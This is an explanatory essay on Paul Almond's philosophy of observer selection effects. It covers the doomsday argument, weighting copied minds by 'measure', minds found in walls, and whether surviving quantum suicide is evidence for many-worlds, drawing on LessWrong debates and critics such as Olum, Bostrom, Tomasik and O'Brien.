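# Paul Almond on observer selection effects, and what his view implies for the doomsday argument

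## The doomsday argument and Almond's surviving writings

An observer selection effect is a bias in evidence that arises because someone has to exist to see the evidence. For instance, people always find themselves on a planet that can support life, so they can infer little from that alone about how common such planets are. The doomsday argument, a much-disputed inference in this area, is that our early place among all the humans who will ever live is evidence that early extinction is more probable than we thought.

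Paul Almond, a former programmer and computing teacher, wrote essays and forum comments on problems related to the doomsday argument from around 2009 to 2011, mostly using puzzles about copied minds and quantum physics. He held that an observer's possible situations have different statistical weights, which he called their measure. His only known statement on the doomsday argument itself is a short comment in which he takes no side.

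### What survives

On LessWrong, a discussion forum about rationality and AI, *Taking Occam Seriously* (steven0461, 2009) recommended Almond's essays. Almond noticed the visitors in his site's logs and joined the thread as PaulUK, a username he later changed to PaulAlmond. When asked who he was, he answered in May 2009 that he wrote in a private capacity and did not work at a university. He also agreed with a reader that his essay on why space has three dimensions was unconvincing, and said he left essays online after changing his mind, at most adding a note. An archived essay is therefore good evidence of his views when he wrote it, but weaker evidence of his later views.

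Almond's website went offline in 2013. Brian Tomasik, an essayist who admired the work but disagreed with parts of it, keeps a list of Internet Archive copies on his site Reducing Suffering. The list includes a seven-part series called "Minds, Substrate, Measure and Value", seven pieces under the heading of quantum suicide, two on evidential decision theory, and many more on AI, atheism and Occam's razor. No title on the list mentions the doomsday argument. Tomasik notes that a few articles disappeared before anyone saved them, so a lost essay on the subject is possible, though nothing points to one. Almond's remark on the doomsday argument is in his LessWrong comments, the other source for his writing.

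### The argument from birth rank

According to Nick Bostrom, in *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of the 2002 book *Anthropic Bias*, the physicist Brandon Carter thought of the doomsday argument first but did not publish it. Bostrom credits the first clear statement in print, in 1989, to the philosopher John Leslie, who had heard rumours of Carter's discovery.

In *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, the cosmologist Ken Olum (2000) works through the Carter-Leslie version with two hypotheses, S and L. Under S, the human race dies out fairly soon, after a total of 200 billion births. Under L, it lasts much longer and the total is 200 trillion. About 60 billion births have happened so far, so someone alive now has a birth rank (a position in the order of all human births) of roughly 60 billion.

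You first assign each hypothesis a prior probability from ordinary evidence about wars, asteroids and so on, without considering your birth rank. In Bostrom's example, the priors are 5% for the small total (S) and 95% for the large one (L). Then you work out how probable your birth rank is under each hypothesis. If you were equally likely to occupy any position in the sequence, the chance of any particular rank is 1 in 200 billion under S and 1 in 200 trillion under L. Your rank is therefore 1,000 times as probable under S as under L.

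Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, multiplies each prior by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the evidence, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. With N for your birth rank:

P(S | N) = P(N | S) P(S) / [P(N | S) P(S) + P(N | L) P(L)]

= 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95/1,000) ≈ 0.98

A 5% chance of the small total has become about 98%.

The result still depends heavily on the prior. Someone who initially gave S one chance in a thousand ends up at about fifty-fifty, while someone who gave it one in a million ends up at about one in a thousand. Leslie stressed that the argument makes early extinction more probable than it seemed but doesn't set a date. The size of the shift also depends on the simplifying assumption that only two totals are possible. With a realistic range of totals, the shift is smoother, and every smaller total becomes more probable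 relative to every larger one.

This arithmetic is uncontroversial for balls in an urn. In Bostrom's example, a man draws from one of two urns, chosen by a fair coin toss. One holds ten numbered balls and the other holds a million. When he draws ball number 7, the probability that he has the ten-ball urn rises from 50% to 99.999%. The doomsday argument also requires that having a birth rank be relevantly like drawing a ball, and people disagree about whether it is.

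Bostrom calls the further claim the self-sampling assumption, or SSA. Under SSA, you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the actual observers in some set, called your reference class. SSA only specifies which conditional probabilities to use, and does not require that a physical lottery took place before your birth.

The choice of reference class alone can decide the answer. Olum imagines that God tosses a fair coin and creates ten humans on heads, or the same ten humans plus 990 chimpanzees on tails. You find that you are human. If chimpanzees belong to your reference class, you had only a 1% chance of being human on tails, so heads is now about 99% likely. If they don't, you were certain to be human either way, and heads stays at 50%. Oddly, your view of the coin depends on whether chimpanzees count as observers, even though you already know you aren't one. The doomsday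 argument has the same problem over whether to count human ancestors and whatever our descendants become.

Some of the popular objections are weaker than that one. One is that a Cro-Magnon who used the argument would have been badly wrong about the future. Bostrom replies in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument* that if every human guesses that they are not among the first tenth of all humans, 90% of them will be right. A method can therefore be good even if it misleads a few early users. Another objection is that we know much more about ourselves than our birth ranks. But a ball is still a random draw after you have examined it under a microscope, and the extra facts change nothing unless they bear on how many balls there are.

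### Gott's version

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a version of his own in 1993, which starts from durations. If nothing is special about the moment at which you come across something, Gott argued, then that moment falls at a random point in its lifetime. There is a 95% chance that it falls in the middle 95%, so that the past makes up between 2.5% and 97.5% of the whole. Rearranging gives:

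t_past / 39 < t_future < 39 × t_past

Gott saw the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. His formula gives it a future of between about ten weeks and 312 years, and it fell twenty years later. For a species 200,000 years old, the formula gives a future of between 5,100 and 7.8 million years. If you count births instead of years, the 60 billion births so far imply between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion more.

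This calculation differs from Leslie's mainly in having no place for a prior. Bostrom illustrates the problem with a terrorist who has a truck full of explosives and plans to blow up Stonehenge tonight. The terrorist would be foolish to predict Stonehenge's future from its age. Gott later added a prior that gives equal probability to every tenfold range of lifetimes, but Olum shows that this doesn't fix the method. With the upper limit Gott suggested, 10 to the power of 5,000,000 years, the Berlin Wall would have started out with a one-in-a-million chance of lasting between one year and 100,000 years.

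The second mistake, which matters more for what follows, is to ignore that longer-lasting things are more likely to be in progress when you look. A phenomenon that lasts twice as long is twice as likely to exist when you look, which exactly offsets your being half as likely to find it at any particular age. Once you include both effects, you can infer from a thing's age only that it has lasted at least that long. Olum gives the example of a radioactive nucleus found in a laboratory. Its age has no bearing on how much longer it will last, but Gott's rule implies that it does.

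Olum examined the Broadway shows that opened between June 1970 and May 1990 and found that Gott's predictions often came out right because the two errors partly cancel. Among shows that outlast the first few months, the number with a given running time happens to fall off at nearly the rate that reproduces Gott's formula. The formula does badly for new shows. In one case, it gives a 97.5% chance of closing within 156 days, but the figure from the data is 78%.

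### Counting possible people

Olum wants to make the same correction for people. The self-indication assumption, or SIA, is the rule that you should treat your existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist, in proportion to their number. The physicist and philosopher Dennis Dieks first raised the idea against the doomsday argument in 1992. If T is the total number of humans on a hypothesis h, SIA multiplies the prior by T and the birth-rank evidence then divides it by T:

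P(h | N) ∝ (1/T) × T × P(h) = P(h)

In the running example, the fact that you exist cuts the probability of the 200 billion total from 5% to about 0.005%, because the rival hypothesis has 1,000 times as many people. Learning your birth rank then multiplies the odds of the 200 billion total by 1,000, which returns its probability to exactly 5%. The estimated risk of extinction therefore depends only on the ordinary evidence.

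The correction is plainly legitimate for radioactive nuclei, since the long-lived and short-lived nuclei all exist and you might have picked up any of them. It is less clear that it's legitimate for humanity, because the people who would have lived if humanity had a longer future may never exist. Olum tries to isolate this difference with two experiments. In both, a coin toss decides whether ten people or a thousand go into numbered rooms, and you find yourself in one of the first ten.

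In one experiment, the experimenter draws the subjects at random from a very large pool. Being in a room is then strong evidence that there are a thousand subjects, but your low room number is equally strong evidence that there are only ten, so the two possibilities are equally likely. In the other, she has promised you a place however the coin lands. Being in a room is then not evidence either way, and your low number makes it 99% likely that there are only ten subjects. The two camps can agree about both cases but disagree about which one resembles being born.

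Olum says we should model ourselves on the random draw, because everyone in it can reason the same way. The promise doesn't allow this, because if a thousand people are in rooms, most of them got there without a guarantee. Modeling yourself on the subject who was guaranteed a room therefore means supposing that you had to exist and most other people did not.

Bostrom answers that you are a sample from the observers who actually exist, because only they ever regard themselves as samples. He says SIA would be right if a messenger had picked someone from among all possible observers and then checked whether that person existed. The messenger could have found that the person didn't exist, whereas you could never have discovered that about yourself.

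That reply is less decisive than it looks because, as Olum points out, a subject in a numbered room also knows that she was chosen and can still use that fact as evidence. But Olum's analogy is imperfect too, because the subjects in the pool were all alive in waiting rooms before the coin toss, while merely possible people were not waiting anywhere.

The main complaint against SIA comes from Bostrom's story of a presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have narrowed the possibilities to two theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other, and they are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them. The philosopher tells them not to bother, since SIA already makes the larger universe about a trillion times more likely.

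Olum accepts most of this. He thinks the philosopher would be right if the two theories really were equally credible before anyone counted observers. But he suggests that they may never be, because a theory may deserve a lower prior in proportion to the size of the universe it proposes. The lower prior would then cancel the boost the larger theory gets from having more observers, and the physicists would have to do their experiment after all. This is a substantial extra assumption, and if it also applied to the number of future humans, it would bring back the doomsday shift.

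Bostrom rejects SIA because of this case, and he rejects the doomsday argument on other grounds. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, a later defence of SIA, however, argues that every rival view must accept the doomsday argument, along with some stranger conclusions.

### Almond's question about cryonics

Almond's comment applies the doomsday argument to a single life, counting observer-moments (brief stretches of experience) instead of whole lives. Cryonics is the practice of preserving people at very low temperature after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. If it worked and gave you an enormously long life, almost all of your observer-moments would be in the far future. Almond asked why, in that case, you are having one of the extraordinarily early ones, and why that isn't a reason to think cryonics will fail.

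Suppose, for illustration, that you will live 80 years if cryonics fails and 80,000 if it works. If you count only your own moments and assume you are equally likely to be in any of them, your being in your present year is 1,000 times as probable if your life is short. Someone who gave cryonics an even chance of working would have to lower that chance to about one in a thousand.

Almond said that he was raising the issue without taking a position, that it needed an answer, and that he could think of at least one. He didn't say what it was. SIA offers an obvious candidate, since a longer life contains more moments in which to find yourself, but there is no evidence that he had this one in mind.

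Almond was not the first to apply the argument to a lifespan. The French mathematician Jean-Paul Delahaye had done so in 1996, and Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver used the idea as a reductio, saying that a believer in the doomsday argument should expect to die before finishing their article. Two of Bostrom's replies bear on Almond. The first is that the prior still counts, and the prior chance of dying in the next half hour is tiny. The second is that the reference class should include other people's moments as well as your own. We know roughly how many people die young and how many die old. Given that knowledge, a random observer-moment is more likely to fall within a long life than a short one, which cancels the shift towards an early death.

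The point about priors also applies to cryonics, but the point about other people is harder to apply, because nobody knows what share of humans will live for thousands of years. That share depends on whether cryonics or something like it works. Bostrom says that suspecting alien civilisations exist leaves the doomsday shift in place unless you also know what fraction of them are short-lived. If we extend this reasoning to cryonics, which Bostrom's text does not do, Almond's question is harder to dismiss than Korb and Oliver's joke.

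The question also assumes that every observer-moment counts equally, which Almond denied in his comments on copied minds and quantum suicide.

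## Almond's case for weighting observers by measure

Almond came to deny that all observer-moments count equally by thinking about copied minds. He gave an example in the discussion under steven0461's post. Suppose someone has copied your mind into software, and you know that you are one of the software versions. Each version sits in a virtual room with a closed box. In a billion of these simulations, identical down to the last bit, you will open the box and see a red ball. In one other, you will see a blue ball. Until the box opens, your experience is the same in all of them.

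Almond thought you should expect red. If each of the billion red simulations and the one blue simulation counts once, the probability of red is 1,000,000,000/1,000,000,001, so red is almost certain. On the rival view, a billion identical runs of one program count as a single run. That leaves two possibilities, the red program and the blue program, and you give each 50% because you have no reason to favor either.

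The dispute so far is only about whether to count machines or programs. Almond went on to argue that the machines themselves can differ in measure, so some count for more than others. He makes this argument in his series "Minds, Substrate, Measure and Value", whose first three parts were already online when the discussion took place.

### Objections to ignoring copies

Almond gave three reasons against the 50/50 answer. The first is that it is too sensitive to trivial changes. If one irrelevant bit is altered in one of the billion red simulations, there are three different programs, two of which end in red, so the probability of red rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Altering 98 of them, each in its own way, raises it to 99%, even though the changes can be far too small for anyone inside to notice. If you count machines instead, the probability doesn't change.

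The second is that a program has no clear boundary. Any physical system is trivially a simulation of itself, so a room with a computer in it is also a simulation of that room. There is then no obvious reason for the program to end at the computer's case rather than at the walls of the room. No two rooms are exactly alike, so if the program includes the room, there are a billion different red programs after all.

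Almond's third reason concerns small voltage differences between computers. One machine may hold a bit at 11.964 volts and another may hold the same bit at 11.985 volts. People treat these as the same because they care about the ones and zeros, but Almond said this was just a preferred interpretation. You could equally regard the machines as running two different programs, each simulating a computer with its own voltages.

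*Are algorithms always arbitrary?*, a philosophy paper on computational theories of consciousness, lists three choices someone has to make before a physical system counts as running an algorithm: where the system ends, which of its inputs and outputs matter, and what their states mean. The first is Almond's boundary problem, and the third includes his problem of how to interpret voltages.

A commenter called loqi, who had read the second essay, defended the 50/50 answer half-heartedly. Loqi wasn't bothered by the sensitivity to small changes, but allowed that it might lead to contradictions elsewhere. Loqi also objected that if a slightly different physical environment makes two programs distinct, the idea of identity applies only to exact physical states. Almond could accept that, because his view doesn't need any two programs to be identical.

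Defenders of the rival view could make a better case by counting different experiences instead of different programs. A few hundredths of a volt make no difference to what anyone sees, so the second and third objections no longer apply. The first still applies in a weaker form. If one red copy sees a very slightly different shade of paint on the wall, there are two red experiences and the probability jumps to 2/3 again.

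### Redundancy in the hardware

The first essay in the series is about what happens when you combine computers. Almond considers how likely you are to be in computer A, B or C when several of them run your mind, and concludes that an implementation with more redundancy is more likely to be the one causing your experiences.

One way to fill in the reasoning is to imagine two identical computers running in step. Pressing each wire of the first against the matching wire of the second until they fuse leaves one computer with wires twice as thick. If the two computers had twice the weight of one, then either half the weight vanished when the wires fused, or the thick-wired computer still has all of it. Almond accepted that the thicker computer has more weight. According to Reducing Suffering's *Is Brain Size Morally Relevant?*, he also held that the thickness of a computer's wires affects the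 moral value of the mind running on it. Tomasik doubts this, and Bostrom rejects it.

The conclusion is hard to believe, but the argument shows that counting machines has its own boundary problem, since anyone who counts a billion computers as a billion observers has to say when two computers become one. Almond avoided this question by making an observer's weight a matter of degree.

### Programs in walls

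The third essay discusses a puzzle that the philosopher John Searle made famous. Searle claimed that the molecules in a wall could count as running WordStar, an old word processor, if you interpret their movements in the right way. Another commenter pointed out that the philosopher Hilary Putnam had published a clearer version two years earlier.

Tomasik explains the trick on his website, Reducing Suffering, with five gas molecules and a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer. If the machine's tape has only three squares in use, five numbers describe its state at any moment: the contents of the three squares, the machine's internal state and the position of its reading head. You record where the five molecules are at three successive moments. Then you write a table that assigns a meaning to each molecule's position at each moment. For example, molecule 3 at one exact position means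 that the third square holds a zero. According to the table, the gas has carried out three steps of the computation.

Putnam and Searle used examples like this against the idea that running the right program is enough for a mind, since walls would then have minds. Almond kept the idea and accepted the consequence. He said he took universal realizability, Searle's term for the claim that any program can be found in any object, "at face value". He even thought that one could find any algorithm in a single electron by using a sufficiently complex interpretation. Tomasik is unconvinced about the electron, because an implementation normally needs a separate physical state for each state of the computation.

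If every wall contains versions of you about to see red balls, blue balls and everything else, and all of them count equally, you have no reason to expect anything in particular. Almond therefore needed a way to give most of these versions almost no weight.

### The mind that encrypts itself

To show that the weight should fall gradually, Almond imagined a single piece of software containing a mind and the virtual world it lives in. The software encrypts itself repeatedly, and each step makes it slightly harder to tell that a mind is there. The process has no end, which raises the question of at what point the mind ceases to exist.

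Any answer that names a step looks arbitrary, since the step before it was almost the same. Saying that the mind comes to exist only partially doesn't help much, because it is unclear what partial existence would be like for the mind. Almond answered that nothing changes for the mind. Its measure falls, but this matters only to someone working out which situation they are likely to be in. If you could be in one situation with measure X or another with measure 0.001X, you should think the first more likely.

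He then combined this with the coloured balls. There are two simulations of you, one about to see a red ball and one about to see a blue ball, and someone keeps making the second one harder to find. After each step, you have to say how strongly you expect blue. If you rule out the blue simulation, you have to explain why you did it then and not a step earlier. If you instead keep lowering its probability without ever ruling it out, Almond said, you have in effect agreed with him.

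One could also stay at 50/50 however well hidden the blue simulation is, arguing that hiding a mind doesn't change what it experiences. Almond replied that 50/50 is right only when the two situations are exactly alike, which real ones never are. That assumes what he needs to show, since anyone who stays at 50/50 denies that being hard to find matters. His real reason for rejecting this option must be that if hidden minds keep their full weight, so do all the minds in the wall, unless something else excludes them.

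### Measure as a share of interpretations

Almond defined measure using what he called interpretation algorithms, procedures that find a program or a mind in the states of a physical object. A mind's measure depends on what proportion of all the possible algorithms for finding something like it succeed. A mind that is harder to find has less measure because fewer algorithms find it.

In the essay, which Reducing Suffering quotes, he linked this to the length of the program. If a short detection program can find an algorithm in an object, many other detection programs should find it too. If only a very long one can, successful interpretations should be rare. A simple count shows why. Suppose detection programs are strings of n bits, so that there are 2ⁿ of them, and suppose the first K bits are enough to find the mind whatever comes after them. The other n − K bits can then take any values,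 and the share of programs that succeed is at least

2ⁿ⁻ᴷ / 2ⁿ = 2⁻ᴷ

Every extra bit needed to find the mind halves this share. Tomasik, who arrived at a similar idea largely on his own, suggests 2⁻ᴷ as one possible weight for an interpretation. Almond was less specific, saying that there were no absolute numbers and that measure was better thought of as a density.

Tomasik's formula can be applied to the ball examples. If each colour has one simulation, disguising the blue one so that finding it takes ten more bits divides its measure by 1,024 and lowers the probability of blue from 50% to about 0.1%. In the example with a billion red simulations and one blue one, disguising each red simulation with 30 extra bits divides its measure by about 1.07 billion. If the measures of separate copies add up, this slightly more than cancels the advantage of having a billion copies, and the probability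 of red drops to about 48%. Copying a mind and making it easier to find thus both increase its total measure, which fits Almond's remark that there are "more ways to find you" in some situations than in others.

One drawback of the formula, which Tomasik points out, is that it gives far more weight to computations that are very simple or run for only a few steps, because even a contorted interpretation of them can be short. Tomasik was assigning moral value and could reply that such computations matter very little. Someone using measure to form expectations needs a different reply, such as counting only computations complex enough to be observers.

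### SilasBarta on where the work is done

In the top-rated comment under steven0461's post, SilasBarta thought there was a real difference between a computer and a wall. The parts that let you read a computer, such as its screen and graphics card, stay the same however long the program runs. With the wall, you have to keep adding to the interpretation, because the next random movement of the molecules is unrelated to the next step of WordStar. The interpreter is therefore doing the computing, and the wall supplies only noise.

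Almond replied that the hidden program might be based on some structure in the object rather than randomness. He also pointed out that if you only want to claim that a computation ran for ten seconds, one fixed interpretation is enough, even if it is very complex. Both replies are fair, but SilasBarta's observation can also support Almond's case. If the interpretation of a wall has to grow with every moment, the measure of a mind in the wall shrinks with every moment while that of a mind in a computer does not, which is the result Almond wanted.

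SilasBarta next proposed a test based on mutual information, which is how much you can learn about one thing by observing another. By this test, if watching an object tells you something about a program's results, the object is at least a partial implementation of the program. Almond said he had held this view in the 1990s but gave it up because it applies to brains as well. Someone would need an algorithm to find your mind in your neurons, so the test implies that your mind might be only partly present.

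The last proposal was to compare the interpreter's length with that of the program it finds. SilasBarta argued that if the interpreter is as long as the program, the object contributes nothing. Almond asked whether a mind corresponding to a program of 10²¹ bits could be conscious when a 10²¹-bit interpreter finds it, yet cease to exist when finding it takes one more bit. SilasBarta answered that a computer is no use if you have to check every answer by hand. Almond agreed, but said he would also reject the computer if the interpreter were one bit shorter than the program, or even much shorter. He concluded that nothing special happens at 10²¹ bits, so anyone who wants a limit there has to postulate it.

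Almond's argument shows that weight should change gradually. This rules out a sudden cut-off but not everything SilasBarta had in mind, because a weight can fall gradually and still reach zero. Suppose the degree to which an object runs a program is the number of bits the object saves, meaning the length of the program minus the length of the interpreter. With a 10²¹-bit program, the saving falls smoothly as the interpreter grows, from almost 10²¹ bits to one bit and then to none. It reaches zero at exactly the point SilasBarta chose.

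SilasBarta also argued that Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, counts against a world full of hidden minds. Almond thought the principle limits our basic assumptions about what exists, not how much follows from them. He compared this to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which has a vast number of branches but doesn't need an extra rule to remove them.

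The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Reducing Suffering discusses, has another way to keep minds out of walls, which doesn't depend on length. He requires a system to follow the program reliably, including the steps it would have taken with different inputs. The gas molecules fail this test because the table fits only what they happened to do. Mallah, in *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations*, also restricts which interpretations count, by requiring the parts of a system's state to carry independent information.

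Chalmers's requirement that a system respond correctly to different inputs is a bigger threat to Almond's argument than a limit on length. An encrypted mind on a working computer would meet the requirement at every stage, so you could stay at 50/50 about the hidden blue simulation without accepting that there are minds in the wall. The requirement has a strange consequence, which Tomasik illustrates with a conscious program running on one fixed input. If you delete the branches that this input never reaches, the program goes through roughly the same steps, yet Chalmers would have to call it less conscious. Almond did not discuss the requirement in his replies to SilasBarta.

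### loqi on location and frames of reference

loqi's main objection was that "which computer am I on?" has no answer when the computers run identical minds. A mind has no location. Only its implementations do, and since the same mind is in A, B and C, these are not separate possibilities among which to divide any probability.

Almond responded by using the coloured balls to make the simulations differ. loqi admitted having no good answer to that example, but still thought it missed the point. Before the box opens, all the simulations contain the same experience, so loqi identified with all of them and expected to see both colours. Almond insisted that the copying was already over and that you were in one simulation or another. He added two more cases. In one, which he compared to quantum suicide, someone is about to switch off 90% of a billion identical machines. In the other, a visitor logs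 in to one of several identical simulations, and you want to know how likely you are to meet them. loqi said that switching off machines only leaves fewer copies of you to find and that, as with the balls, both outcomes of the visitor case are certain to happen.

Tomasik agrees with loqi about identity but with Almond about betting. In the example on Reducing Suffering, one copy of a mind is in a blue room and two are in red rooms, and none of them can see the colour. Tomasik suggests thinking of "I" as all three copies together. Since they will all make the same choice, they should bet on red, so that two of them win. By the same reasoning, you should bet on a red ball in Almond's example even if there is no fact about which simulation you are in. But this reasoning works only if a billion identical winners are better than one, which someone who thinks copies don't count may deny, so it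 can't settle the original dispute.

The other objection was that measure is always relative to something. loqi asked who was doing the finding when Almond spoke of "more ways to find you". An observer too far away for light from the wall to reach them couldn't discover anything about it, whatever algorithm they used. loqi also asked whether a mind that encrypts itself but gives the key to a few friends is easy or hard to find.

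Almond's definition resolves part of this. It covers all possible algorithms, including ones with the key already built in, so it makes no difference who has the key. But the algorithms still need an input, and loqi wanted to know how to choose it. Almond replied that every interpretation of an object produces something just as real, and that an algorithm with no input would still describe objects. Those objects would exist too, so physical reality would need no starting material.

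Even then, the proportion of algorithms that find a mind depends on the language you write them in. A language with a single command for finding your mind would give you an enormous measure. Almond had written a separate essay about choosing a neutral language for Occam's razor. Elsewhere in the discussion, he described its method, which is to test two languages against each other, without using a third, to see which is less biased towards particular uses. If this worked, it would also help with measure, although he did not make that connection there. One reader objected that it would only exchange one bias for another.

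Almond answered each of SilasBarta's objections but did not reply to loqi's last comment. In it, loqi repeated that both colours were certain to be seen, and asked how universal realizability could produce any statistics. Loqi suggested that if observers are themselves computations, an observer can find a program in an object only if the two are correlated, so not every interpretation is available to everyone.

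Almond later wrote in the same discussion that Part 4 would address some of the objections from LessWrong members, and that he hoped Part 5 would extend the theory from minds to the whole of reality. He seems to have changed this plan, since the list on Reducing Suffering gives Part 4 the title "The Cosmological Many-Interpretations View", which sounds more like what he had intended for Part 5. Part 6 is titled "Further Justification". Part 4 or Part 6 could include replies to loqi, but the titles don't show whether he ever gave any.

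## Survival and existence as evidence

Almond imagined someone switching off 90% of a billion identical simulations and compared this to quantum suicide, a thought experiment in which a quantum event with two equally likely outcomes determines whether an observer dies instantly or is unharmed. According to the many-worlds interpretation, both outcomes happen, each in its own branch of reality, so the observer always survives in some branch. This raises the question of what survivors can infer from having survived.

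This is purely a puzzle about evidence. Even Turchin (2018), who takes the idea of surviving in other branches more seriously than most writers do, insists in *Forever and Again* that it is a strong argument against suicide, not for it.

### Ten rounds at even odds

Suppose the observer has survived ten rounds. Let M be many-worlds and C a collapse theory, in which only one outcome of each event happens. Under C, the chance of surviving all ten rounds is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1,024. Under M, some branch is certain to contain a survivor. Since the dead observe nothing, people who make the usual claim conclude that the observer was certain to experience survival. Bayes' theorem then gives:

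P(M | survival) / P(C | survival) = [1 / (1/1,024)] × P(M) / P(C) = 1,024 × P(M) / P(C)

Someone who started out undecided would now be 99.9% sure of many-worlds. In the Physics Forums thread *Quantum Suicide*, GreyPilgrim attributes a similar result to the physicist Max Tegmark: after n rounds, the experimenter can rule out collapse with certainty 1 − 0.5ⁿ. Like Gott's formula, this one doesn't include a prior probability. But someone who initially gave many-worlds a one-in-a-million chance should think it only about 0.1% likely after ten rounds.

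The thread's title is the question of why only the experimenter is convinced. Suppose a friend watches from a safe distance. The friend is alive in every branch, so has a 1/1,024 chance of seeing the experimenter survive ten times under either theory, and seeing this favours neither. The two can then tell each other everything they know and still disagree, with the experimenter at 99.9% and the friend at 50%.

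### Almond's denial

Almond rejected the usual claim about the many-worlds interpretation (MWI) in two essays, both called "Repeated quantum suicide would not suggest that MWI is correct". The subtitle of the first, from 2010, applies this conclusion to the experimenter too. The second, from 2011, offers "a stronger version of the argument".

Almond outlined his reasoning in a LessWrong comment in August 2010. He said that you have to consider the measure of the observer-moment you find yourself in. If it is very low, you should be as surprised as if you had got there by ordinary luck. After ten rounds, the surviving moment has 1/1,024 of the measure the observer started with. If that is also the probability of finding yourself in it, the likelihood ratio is

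(1/1,024) / (1/1,024) = 1

and survival is no evidence for either theory. The experimenter and the friend now agree.

Writing as PaulAlmond, Almond said the evidence was overwhelmingly in favour of many-worlds, on the same grounds of simplicity he had given SilasBarta, so he wasn't arguing against many-worlds itself. He found it strange that people object to a huge number of worlds but not to a huge number of galaxies. In his view, a split creates nothing new. The same wavefunction (the mathematical object that describes the quantum state) is just "sliced more thinly", and the survivor of ten rounds is in a very thin slice.

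The usual claim needs more support than it generally gets, because its defenders have to explain why deadly coin tosses are different from harmless ones. Suppose you toss a quantum coin ten times and write down the results. Whatever sequence you get, many-worlds made it certain that someone would see it, while under a collapse theory its probability was 1/1,024. If that certainty were enough to support many-worlds, every possible sequence would favour it by 1,024 to 1. Turchin cites a related warning from Bostrom that in an infinite universe every possible observation is made by someone, so observations can't test theories if we reason only from the fact that someone made them.

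Almond also thought that someone in an extremely low-measure moment would have reason to suspect a trick. To put numbers on this, suppose you initially think there is one chance in a thousand that someone has rigged the device so that you always survive, and you divide the rest equally between the two theories. After ten rounds, the probabilities are:

| Hypothesis | Before | After, on the usual claim | After, on Almond's weighting |
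| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rigged device | 0.1% | 0.2% | 50.6% |
| Genuine device, many-worlds | 49.95% | 99.7% | 24.7% |
| Genuine device, collapse | 49.95% | 0.1% | 24.7% |

After twenty rounds, Almond's weighting gives a 99.9% probability that the device is rigged. He concluded, oddly, that if quantum suicide worked, repeating it would put you in a situation you couldn't rationally believe you were in. A genuine survivor would be wrong to think the device was rigged, but so would someone who survived by luck in a single world.

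### What the survivor learns

The best defence of the usual claim is O'Brien's *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* (2025), which responds to the philosopher David Papineau. In 2004, Papineau reached the same conclusion as Almond. He said that many-worlds guarantees that someone survives, but survivors also learn that they themselves survived, which is no more likely under many-worlds than under any other theory.

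O'Brien asks what this extra fact could be. When you measure a particle's spin and see "up", you learn something, because you could have found yourself in the branch where the result was "down". In quantum suicide, you could not have found yourself in the other branch, because nobody is alive there. Afterwards, "I" can only refer to the survivor, so "I am the survivor" is a tautology. The only evidence left is that there is a survivor, which many-worlds guarantees and a collapse theory makes very unlikely. This is why harmless coin tosses are different.

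According to O'Brien, Papineau can avoid this only by adopting a view of identity from the philosopher David Lewis. On that view, two people with identical pasts existed all along, and you were always one of them. By surviving, you would learn which one you were. But nothing physical or psychological distinguished the two before the split, so the difference between them would have to be a further fact about identity. Many supporters of many-worlds like the theory because it assumes so little, and some, such as the physicist Sean Carroll, explicitly reject facts of this kind.

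Almond's version is less vulnerable to this objection because it doesn't depend on who the survivor is. It needs only the survivor's measure, which here comes from the Born rule, the standard rule for calculating probabilities in quantum mechanics. O'Brien also has a reply to appeals to that rule. He accepts using it to predict what will happen, but thinks that what you should expect to experience is a separate question, which only makes sense if someone will be there to have the experience. He therefore leaves out the branches where you are dead and rescales the probabilities of the rest to add up to one. This gives the surviving moment a probability of 1 instead of 1/1,024.

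Papineau calls this "premature renormalisation". He agrees that survivors can be certain afterwards that they survived, but says they can't apply that certainty to the time before the experiment, when the chance of surviving a single round was 50%. O'Brien answers that under the many-worlds interpretation there was no such objective chance, because both outcomes were going to happen. The branches differ in intensity, and the dispute is about how intensities should guide expectations.

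Almond's argument therefore depends on not rescaling, which he assumes in the comment but doesn't defend. His coloured balls example doesn't support this assumption, because every simulation in it contains someone who will open the box.

A better defence of Almond adds a delay. Suppose that in each round the observer who is going to die lives for another minute without knowing the result. Under many-worlds, both versions are alive during that minute, and each should think there is a 50% chance of being the one who will survive. The chance is also 50% under a collapse theory, so being alive after the minute favours neither theory. The same is true if the delay is a second or a microsecond, but on the usual view, the evidence from ten rounds jumps from 1:1 to 1,024:1 when the delay reaches zero. Almond used the self-encrypting mind to attack a similar jump. The list on Reducing Suffering includes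 his essay "Delayed Quantum Suicide", and he may have made a similar argument there.

O'Brien calls the objection from delay powerful, and confines his argument to cases with no delay. His example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everyone before they could notice it. He also doubts that there is always a fact about when the branching happened. If the decay started five billion light years away, you could say that we had been in a doomed branch for a very long time, or that the branching reached us only when the decay did. He may well be right, but if so, it is hard to see how a 1,024-fold difference in the evidence could depend on which description we choose. Almond's weighting gives the same answer under either description, which I think is the best reason to prefer it.

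### Turchin on Almond's other essays

Three of Almond's other essays have the subtitle "Assuming you will survive quantum suicide may be simplistic", so they concern what to expect before a quantum suicide attempt. Turchin reports an argument that matches one of them, "Quantum Suicide and Inconsistency". Everyone agrees that an observer can die if many-worlds is false. People who expect to survive quantum suicide say that if many-worlds is true, it is no longer coherent to say the observer dies, even in the branches where the bomb goes off. Almond thought this change in the description was unjustified, because an observer who can die in a single world can also die in some of many branches.

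Turchin replies that it depends on what makes someone the same person. If identity depends only on information, it doesn't matter how many copies remain, but if it depends on measure, losing measure might amount to dying. He adds that if being absent from a branch counted as death, we would all be dying in millions of ways every second. This seems weak to me, since never having been in a branch is different from having died in it.

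Turchin also cites Almond's earlier essay, "Civilization-Level Quantum Suicide" (2008), which considers what would follow if the idea worked. A whole civilisation might try to use it to experience only the outcomes it wanted, and would then disappear from almost every branch. This could explain why we see no sign of aliens. But the explanation works only if nearly all civilisations take this risk, and Turchin thinks it unlikely that every one would.

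### Why space has three dimensions

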